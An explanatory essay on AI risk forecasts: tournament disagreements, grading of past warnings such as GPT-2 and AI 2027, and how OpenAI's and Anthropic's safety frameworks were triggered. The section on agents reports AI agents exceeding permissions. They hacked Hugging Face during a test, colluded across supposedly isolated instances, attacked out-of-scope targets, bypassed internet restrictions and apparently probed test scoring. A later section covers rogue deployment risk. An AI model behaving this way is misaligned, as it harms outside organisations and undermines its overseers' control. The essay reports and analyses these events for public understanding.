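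A "yes" would widen the gap between this pair, so all the expected agreement comes from a "no". The concerned participant would worry less after several years without these abilities, while the sceptic would hardly react to either answer. Other sceptics would react more. The median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes", but gave that answer only a 1% chance.

Events before 2030 could still matter a lot. The 5% is an average that depends on what the participants expect, and the sceptics expect few surprises. If the concerned group is right that a "yes" has a 25% chance, a tenfold rise in the median sceptic's estimate is far more likely than the sceptics think. Even after that rise, the two medians would be 1% and 25%, which is still a very large disagreement.

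The figure also applies to only one question at a time. Ten unrelated questions that each closed 5% of the remaining gap would together close about 40% of it. But real questions overlap, since AI that can copy itself can probably also write other AI systems. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how participants would react to several surprises at once.

Evidence from before 2030 might settle so little for several reasons. Most of the period up to 2100 comes afterwards. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% also can't consistently expect to change her mind much. If she thought there was more than a 10% chance that her estimate would rise above 1%, it would already have to be above 0.1%. And the groups were often not arguing about what 2030 would look like. They gave similar probabilities, 90% and 88%, that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, but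 they disagreed about whether such systems would develop goals that threaten humanity, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

In the tournament's benchmark results, the experts were better at predicting what AI would be able to do. The main reason for caution about these results is that a test score can't show what goals a more powerful system would have or whether a government would stop it in time.

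The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers extended the period to a thousand years and included other severe harms, such as the loss of half the population. The concerned group's median was then 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. If the sceptics are right about the date, we should expect both 2030 and 2100 to be calm, whatever happens later.

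### Questions about what people will say

Each group expected to learn most by 2030 from whether its own allies changed their views. Concerned participants would cut their median estimate from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, halved theirs. The median sceptic would not change their estimate in response. Sceptics cared more about whether superforecasters became more worried.

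It can be reasonable to follow people whose judgement one trusts, since they may have seen new evidence. But when people on one side change their minds, the other side has not agreed to treat that as a test. The answer to the question about alignment researchers would be expected to increase disagreement in the middle pair by about 10%.

Forecasting projects often rely on opinions because facts about advanced AI are hard to define. One tournament question that resolves in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Anyone will be able to check what Bostrom has said, though he could be wrong about whether AGI exists.

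Opinion questions are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reported one result as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, then corrected it after criticism. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched the "rapid" scenario.

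An expert's probability of rapid AI progress can differ from her prediction of how many panelists will say it happened. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 10% chance and thinks the whole panel would recognise it if it came. If she also thinks one in seven of her colleagues would call slower progress rapid, she should expect about 23% of the panel to say progress was rapid, more than twice her own probability. In 2030 the institute can check her prediction about her colleagues by asking them, but a correct prediction would not show that her 10% was right.

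### What the answers could change

The size of the gap between two groups matters less to a planner than whether the answer to a question would change what she should do. With the invented costs used earlier, a government should prepare if the risk of catastrophe is above 0.4% and halt development if it is above 9.6%. The median sceptic, at 0.1%, would do neither, but she should support preparing if METR reported the dangerous abilities and her estimate rose to 1%. The median concerned participant would favour a halt whether or not METR reported them, because her estimate would be 25% or about 23%. The question about alignment researchers could change her plan, because if an answer lowered her estimate to 6%, she should prefer preparing to halting.

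So a question may still be worth asking even if it closes very little of the gap. Some planning can also go ahead without an answer. Several sceptics thought that a 1% risk was high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die. When Hadshar and the institute's other researchers asked participants in the 2022 tournament how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. Some analysts would go further and rely less on probabilities because, as *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, by the research centre CSET, argues, uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness.

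These plans rely on forecasters changing their minds in the way they said they would. Tetlock's political experts mostly found reasons to keep their views, and participants could do the same after a "yes" on the METR question. One sceptic said in advance that models might have the three abilities "only barely", and that a "yes" would probably lead people to improve their safeguards. A concerned participant said a "yes" would make her slightly less worried, because it would mean the tests were good enough to catch the behaviour. Either could be right, but the researchers recorded what participants said they would believe after a "yes", so in 2031 anyone can compare those answers with what the participants say then.

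## How published warnings about AI have fared

Some published warnings about AI are now old enough that readers can start to check them. For each one, they can check whether its condition was met, whether the period it covers has ended, and whether the harm occurred. The answers depend on the original wording, which is often milder than the version people remember.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but released only a small version of it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the malicious uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam. The announcement doesn't contain the words "too dangerous to release", though many people remember OpenAI describing GPT-2 that way. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right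 decision today".

Over the next nine months, OpenAI released larger versions in stages and gave some research groups early access. By August, it knew of five other groups that had built their own copies of the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. OpenAI released the full model in November.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although the company's research partners had found that misuse was possible. One group adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and survey respondents gave the full model's writing an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10.

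The warning's condition was therefore met in November 2019, when anyone could download the full model. The warning had no end date. OpenAI's reassuring finding is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI published it the same day as the full model, so it covered only the smaller versions and other people's copies. OpenAI also admitted that it could not be aware of every threat, and spammers don't usually disclose which software they use.

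GPT-2 probably wasn't good enough to be worth misusing. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent, and criminals have since used much better models to write phishing messages. That supports the general worry but not the decision to withhold GPT-2. The best defence of the decision is that it had few downsides. A nine-month delay is closer to the "prepare" option in the earlier example than to a halt, and a small chance of harm can justify it.

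### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that tens of thousands of people eventually signed. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not agree, and several have since built far more powerful systems.

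"Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter published in 2023, proposed a pause of at least six months and gave no date for a disaster. Some people mock it because six months passed and nothing terrible happened. The letter claimed that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity", and it raised its most serious concern as a question: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

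Companies carried on without a pause, so the condition has been met, but people have not lost control of their civilisation. This barely counts against the letter, because a claim that something "can" pose a risk is compatible with almost any number of years without a catastrophe. For the same reason, nothing that has happened since can show that the signatories were right about the worst case. If a signatory had given a probability and a date, critics could have checked that forecast.

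### Help for novices in biology

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that people can't find in textbooks or on Google. Extrapolating from the AI of the time, he saw a substantial risk that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" within two to three years unless developers and governments introduced suitable safeguards. He said this would make many more people capable of a large-scale attack.

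The three years ended in July 2026, and no such attack is publicly known. This is weak evidence about the warning, because developers added safeguards, so the condition was only partly met, and because an attack also requires someone who wants to carry one out. A more useful test is whether AI helps an untrained person do the laboratory work, which is the step Amodei was worried about.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, describes a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models. Four people in the AI group (about 5.2%) and five in the internet group (about 6.6%) completed all the core tasks.

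The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 could not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that AI gave no help. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a large difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and from the pooled results the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI was a hindrance.

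The trial also did not test people who already have some training, and its models were more than a year old by late 2026. Its results are therefore not enough to dismiss a warning about newer, more capable models. But anyone who warned about AI and expected the 2025 models to help beginners dramatically was wrong, and should be less confident about the next generation.

### Agents that exceeded their permissions

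Warnings about AI agents, systems that act on a computer with little supervision, have had a more direct test. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or keep it going if the company tried hard to shut it down. But it expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible "in the coming months".

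In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Nobody had asked them to attack the company. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR later investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

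At the end of July, Anthropic similarly disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

The UK AI Security Institute found related behaviour in a simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's newest model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older OpenAI model. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards for the test, so the rate should be lower in ordinary use.

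These incidents confirm the warning that agents would exceed their permissions. The warning's condition was met, and the incidents harmed real companies soon after METR's report. OpenAI and Anthropic took them seriously enough to pause some of their work.

However, the incidents were not small-scale AI takeovers. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, and there is no sign that they were trying to gain lasting power. They were also taking a hacking test, so attacking the wrong target was a smaller departure from their task than it would be for an agent asked to do the accounts.

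How much the incidents should worry an observer depends on what each side expected. If the worried side thought such incidents were 60% likely by 2026 and the sceptics thought they were 20% likely, an observer who started at even odds should now consider the worried view 75% likely to be right. If the sceptics also thought they were 60% likely, she should stay at 50%. Few people on either side seem to have written down a probability beforehand, so both sides can now claim to be unsurprised.

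### What AI 2027 claimed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave critics much more to check. It tells a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research and produce superintelligence by the end of 2027. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which AI kills nearly everyone by 2030, and a "slowdown" ending, in which people keep control of it.

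Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their "goal is predictive accuracy" and called the story their best guess, so critics are entitled to grade it as a forecast, even though a story this detailed would usually be a scenario. The slowdown ending is a partial exception, because the team added it to show a more hopeful outcome after reaching the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next.

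A detailed scenario can be a forecaster's best guess and still be unlikely. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. If a story has 20 independent steps and each is 90% likely, the chance that all of them happen is only 12%.

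The title caused another misunderstanding. In November 2025, the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, while their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. Her most likely year would be 2027, but she would give AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by the end of that year, and her median would be the end of 2029.

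One reader accused Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, of having told everyone that there was a year left, "maybe two". In the comments on his team's AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo called this uncharitable and recalled that his median had been 2028 and Lifland's 2030 or 2032. The reader answered that many other people also associated the team with great confidence in 2027. Both have a point. The team did publish its uncertainty, but anyone who puts a year in a title should expect people to remember it, as they remembered the figure of 65,000 deaths from swine flu.

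### Grading the scenario

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its *AI 2027* scenario. For each measurable prediction, it calculated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65%.

| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
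| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew as predicted. The mean of all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%. The team preferred to average by category so that computing power would not dominate. This gives 58–66%, and the team deserves credit for basing its headline on the method that gives lower scores.

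The story's estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research did badly because they started too high. After publication, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI, and the team concluded that it had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. Progress on this measure therefore looked close to zero, although the team thought that the real speed-up had grown.

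Most of the verbal predictions did well. For example, the story correctly has AI "personal assistants" struggling to find users while coding agents become popular. But the team admits that some of these predictions were easy because they described things already true in April 2025. The team graded others generously. The story has a model in late 2025 that "could offer substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons", and the team judged this to be on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their own risk ratings. Those ratings are partly precautionary. The laboratory trial, published at about the same time, is better evidence, and it found no clear benefit for novices.

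Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the story again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and estimated that real events were moving at 70–90% of its pace. Some of the improvement may come from dropping the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks. These included one of the worst misses, on SWE-bench Verified, where AI had gained only 2.5 of the 13 percentage points that the story predicted.

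The team also found a larger failure in its August grading. In the story, the Chinese government brings its country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority, but the team saw no sign of this. It also conceded that the leading American companies had not reached the level of security the story describes.

A pace score is a useful summary, but it makes a scenario hard to refute. If events had moved at 30% of the predicted speed, the team could have kept the scenario and pushed back its dates. The team's method allows for events "veering off in a different direction entirely", but the team hasn't specified how many failed predictions like the one about China would count as that.

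The score also leaves out the claims that make the scenario a warning, which are about whether AI will pursue the goals people intend. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that the team can grade benchmarks and revenue, but nobody can yet grade these claims, because a model can appear well behaved until something goes wrong.

### Changing dates

The team used the grading to rescale its dates. In the story, AI progresses rapidly from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team also expected growth in computing power to slow, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

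Members of the AI Futures Project have revised their forecasts in both directions. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it up to mid-2028, and the August update made it slightly earlier still.

The largest change came in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

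Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which would put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now think that AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down.

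That is a large revision to base mostly on one investigation of one company. METR had unusual access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the result. METR also would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3, in which case the story's lead would shrink or vanish.

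The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also takes the danger seriously, drew a more cautious conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He advises against plans that need more time than that, and against plans that would fail if the crucial events came later. This seems right, given how far the team's own dates moved in a single year. People who declared *AI 2027* refuted in early 2026 or vindicated in November were too hasty, since 2027 hadn't started.

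The team also changed what its forecast dates mean. It admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had never made clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. From August 2026, its dates are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so if companies agree to a long pause in 2027, a missed date will not count against the new forecasts.

The team announced the condition before the date had passed, which is much better than adding it afterwards, though a critic may still suspect that it serves to excuse a failed forecast. A planner who is considering a slowdown also needs to know what would happen without one. The original story had no such condition, so any part that doesn't happen should still count against it, whatever the reason.

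### Sceptics and optimists by the same standard

Sceptics have made failed predictions too. In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He said even a "GPT-5000" would not, because the information isn't in any text. Text-trained models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. LeCun's prediction had no condition or end date, but it could still be proved wrong because one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that something will never happen.

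In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his midterm exam, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would earn A's on five out of six of his exams before 2029. Two months later, he reported that GPT-4 had got an A. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 also underestimated its progress.

People who worry about AI have also underestimated its progress. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. His forecast was too low if METR's estimate is right.

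Enthusiasts have a poor record as well. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 as mostly false. Another commentator gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous unsolved problems in mathematics, during 2025, and none did. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 cited by the AI Futures Project, participants overestimated the best SWE-bench Verified score (they predicted 88%, and it was 81%) but underestimated the revenue of leading AI companies by about half.

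Some sceptical predictions are still open. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a response to *AI 2027*, predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing "particularly scary" would have happened and AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving". The Hugging Face break-in and METR's findings seem to count against both predictions, but the period isn't over, and METR found that human researchers were still in charge of the work at Anthropic. The wording is also loose enough that almost any outcome short of a disaster could be called a success, which is as much a fault here as a vague deadline is in a warning.

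None of these failures refutes the sceptics' view of the danger. LeCun was wrong about what a text-trained model could learn, but that is a separate question from whether a more capable model would be hard to control. Similarly, *AI 2027* could prove right about the speed of progress and wrong about the outcome.

### How many warnings of catastrophe have been tested

The main warnings can be sorted by the three questions from the start.

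| Warning | Was the condition met? | Is the period over? | Has the harm occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of GPT-2 (2019) | Yes | No end date | OpenAI found no strong evidence by November 2019 |
| Loss of control, in the open letter (2023) | Yes | No end date | No |
| Large biological attacks (Amodei, 2023) | Partly | Yes | No known case |
| Agents acting without permission (METR, June 2026) | Yes | "Coming months" | Yes, on a limited scale |
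| AI takeover in *AI 2027* (2025) | Not yet | No, the story runs to 2030 | No |

Three of these warnings are about catastrophe: the letter, Amodei's testimony and the takeover in *AI 2027*. None has been properly tested. The letter gave no date or probability, safeguards partly removed the condition on which Amodei's warning depended, and nobody has built the superhuman systems that *AI 2027* describes.

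Two other prominent warnings are also unresolved. Nobody has built the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares think would kill everyone. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) made forecasts similar to those in *AI 2027*, and *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* marks its largest claims, an "intelligence explosion" and superintelligence, as pending. These are well-known examples, not a complete list, but they suggest that events have not clearly confirmed or refuted any warning of AI catastrophe.

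Tests of lesser claims can still change the estimated risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe can happen only if AI progress is very fast. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(fast progress) × P(catastrophe | fast progress)

A worried observer puts the chance that fast AI progress would lead to catastrophe at 30%, and a sceptic puts it at 1%. Both initially think fast progress is 20% likely, so they estimate the risk of catastrophe from it at 6% and 0.2%. If both read METR's findings and raise the chance of fast progress to 60%, their estimates triple to 18% and 0.6%.

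The sceptic and the worried observer still disagree by a factor of 30, because they have learned nothing about what would happen if progress were fast. But both should change their plans if, as in the earlier example, preparing is worthwhile above 0.4% and a halt above 9.6%. The sceptic, who would have done nothing, should now prepare, and the worried observer, who would have prepared, should now support a halt.

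## What happened when AI safety rules were triggered

Companies that build AI have to decide what to do about its dangers. Several have published rules for when a dangerous capability should lead to extra safeguards or a delay, and since 2025 their models have begun to trigger those rules.

### How an if-then commitment works

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives the general form of these rules. If an AI model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, the first company to adopt it.

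His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if", which he calls a tripwire, is that the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only in a form that reliably withholds such advice from a determined user. The developer must also secure the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, well enough that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

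The commitment has no date, so someone who expects the capability next year and someone who never expects it can both accept the rule. The sceptic thinks it will require little more than some testing. But a company that intends to keep the commitment still has to think about dates. If the safeguards take two years to build and the tests give six months' warning, the company must start building well before the warning comes, or else stop and wait for the safeguards. Karnofsky therefore suggests that companies predict when their models will reach each tripwire and plan their safeguards around that.

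Each commitment relies on the conditional forecast that a catastrophe becomes much more likely if people can use a model with this capability and no safeguards. A company that keeps its commitment prevents that condition, so it can't test the forecast by waiting. Karnofsky describes an experiment that could partly test it in advance. Novices would attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble weapons work, and half of them could message a human expert, who stands in for a future AI. If the expert made no difference, an AI that gave equally good advice probably wouldn't either, and the tripwire would be set at the wrong capability.

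It is hard to determine whether a model has crossed the tripwire. The ideal experiment would have novices build real weapons, so developers mostly use quick tests, such as questions about biology. These tests are easier than helping a novice build a weapon, so a model that fails them is probably safe, but passing doesn't establish whether a model is dangerous.

Suppose one in five new models has the dangerous capability. Every model that has it passes the quick test, and so do half of the models that lack it. A model that passes has a 33% chance of being dangerous (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4)), so its developer can neither rule out the danger nor show that it exists. Most decisions companies have since made under these rules were about models in roughly this position.

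### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" labels

Under the version of OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, that Karnofsky described in 2024, OpenAI rated each model's risk in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, after allowing for safeguards. It could release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. It also had to protect the weights of any model with High capabilities. A High label therefore mainly restricts release, while a Critical label also restricts development. In either case, OpenAI can proceed once it judges that the safeguards are good enough.

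In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. It released both with extra safeguards.

This can be a sensible way to use an unproven forecast. Take the model with a 33% chance of being dangerous, and suppose that a dangerous model without safeguards has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The overall chance of disaster is then about 1.7%. Under the invented costs to society used earlier, that justifies adding safeguards but not halting. A company's threshold for halting is probably higher than the public's, because it may lose customers to rivals if it halts and would bear only part of the harm if it caused a catastrophe.

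GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. Under OpenAI's definition for cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and that its framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI did not apply the Critical label until 1 September, so for more than three weeks it restricted its own work because Astra might have reached that level.

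On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. According to *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026), the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

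When OpenAI gave Astra the Critical label, its highest danger rating, it also said that it would soon release the model widely. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company would limit the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. The release began two days later. This is consistent with the framework if the safeguards work, and OpenAI itself judges whether they work well enough.

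The commitment seems to have changed what OpenAI did, since companies rarely slow down their most important product for no reason. The framework's contribution is less clear. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only a month earlier, and OpenAI attributed the training pause partly to the speed of its own research. It might have paused after such an embarrassing incident even without a written threshold.

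OpenAI's next two decisions had little to do with capability thresholds. According to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026), the first was prompted by an agent that got around restrictions on its internet access during training. In late September, OpenAI announced a pause in other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever these involved tools, a term it defined broadly. Days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what people had authorised it to do.

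In both cases, OpenAI was responding to its models' behaviour rather than their capabilities. A rule triggered only by a new capability would miss a model that is no more capable than the last one but follows instructions less reliably. Companies could write if-then commitments about behaviour too, such as a promise not to release a model that exceeds its permissions in more than a stated share of tests. Outsiders could then check the result against a limit the company had set beforehand.

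### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge.

Anthropic (2026) thinks parts of the old policy worked. In May 2025, it introduced stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. These include classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the original. Governments in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers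 to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and this mostly didn't happen. One reason was that the evidence fell in what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity", which made it hard to persuade rivals to slow down. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

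Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favours competitiveness over safety and the difficulty of the later safeguards. RAND considers security strong enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model's weights "currently not possible". A company that had promised such security before going further might therefore have to stop for years.

Anthropic's new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. The same concern came up in the earlier regret table, where a halt looked much worse once a critic added a world in which a careless rival builds the system anyway.

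Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that could dramatically accelerate research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, all its competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic will wait until it can match them. Neither promise would require Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation that worries many people most. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Any company is free to do that, so planners learn little from this about when Anthropic would pause.

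In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge was weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From the second version on, a footnote said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for letting people believe that the pledge was binding.

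Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. They also think the world has lost a useful signal, because a pause is expensive and so shows that a company takes the danger seriously. Anthropic will instead publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it called the risk unacceptable in a report but defended the release, that would probably attract much less attention than a pause. Other companies may also weaken their own promises and cite Anthropic as an excuse.

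Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. If Anthropic had kept the pledge, it would eventually have had to pause and fall behind or use the footnote, and using the footnote would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would have had such serious consequences. They think it is better to be open about a promise that the company wouldn't keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher about the retreat from firm commitments, but agrees that breaking them openly is better than breaking them silently later.

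That is a good defence of Anthropic's honesty in 2026, but not of the original pledge. The pledge to pause if safeguards weren't ready was itself a conditional forecast of what the company would do. A government that relied on it in 2025 when deciding how much to prepare would have been using a bad forecast. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He led the development of the rewritten policy, which Anthropic adopted seventeen months after his warning.

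### Two thresholds for weapons

Anthropic's new policy has separate thresholds for two kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers non-novel weapons. A model crosses it if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for such models, whatever its competitors do.

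The higher threshold concerns novel weapons, which could be worse than any existing weapon an attacker could copy. At this threshold, Anthropic promises to extend protections of the same strength to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect them. It recommends that the whole industry go further, so that even well-funded teams would be unlikely to defeat the safeguards or steal the weights, but it doesn't promise to do this alone.

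Anthropic reworded the higher threshold in May 2026. The new wording appears in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| | Wording in February 2026 | Wording in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| What the model can do | Significantly help them | Replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, from design to use of the weapon |
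| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The July threshold covers a model that could replace the specialist in making a weapon as deadly as COVID-19, which the February threshold did not. It no longer covers a model that could greatly help an expert team make something far worse but couldn't replace the specialist. Anthropic says the change better reflects the danger it is worried about. That may be right, since scarce expertise could well be the main obstacle. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's models are becoming more dangerous simply by comparing a March finding that the threshold wasn't crossed with the same finding from August.

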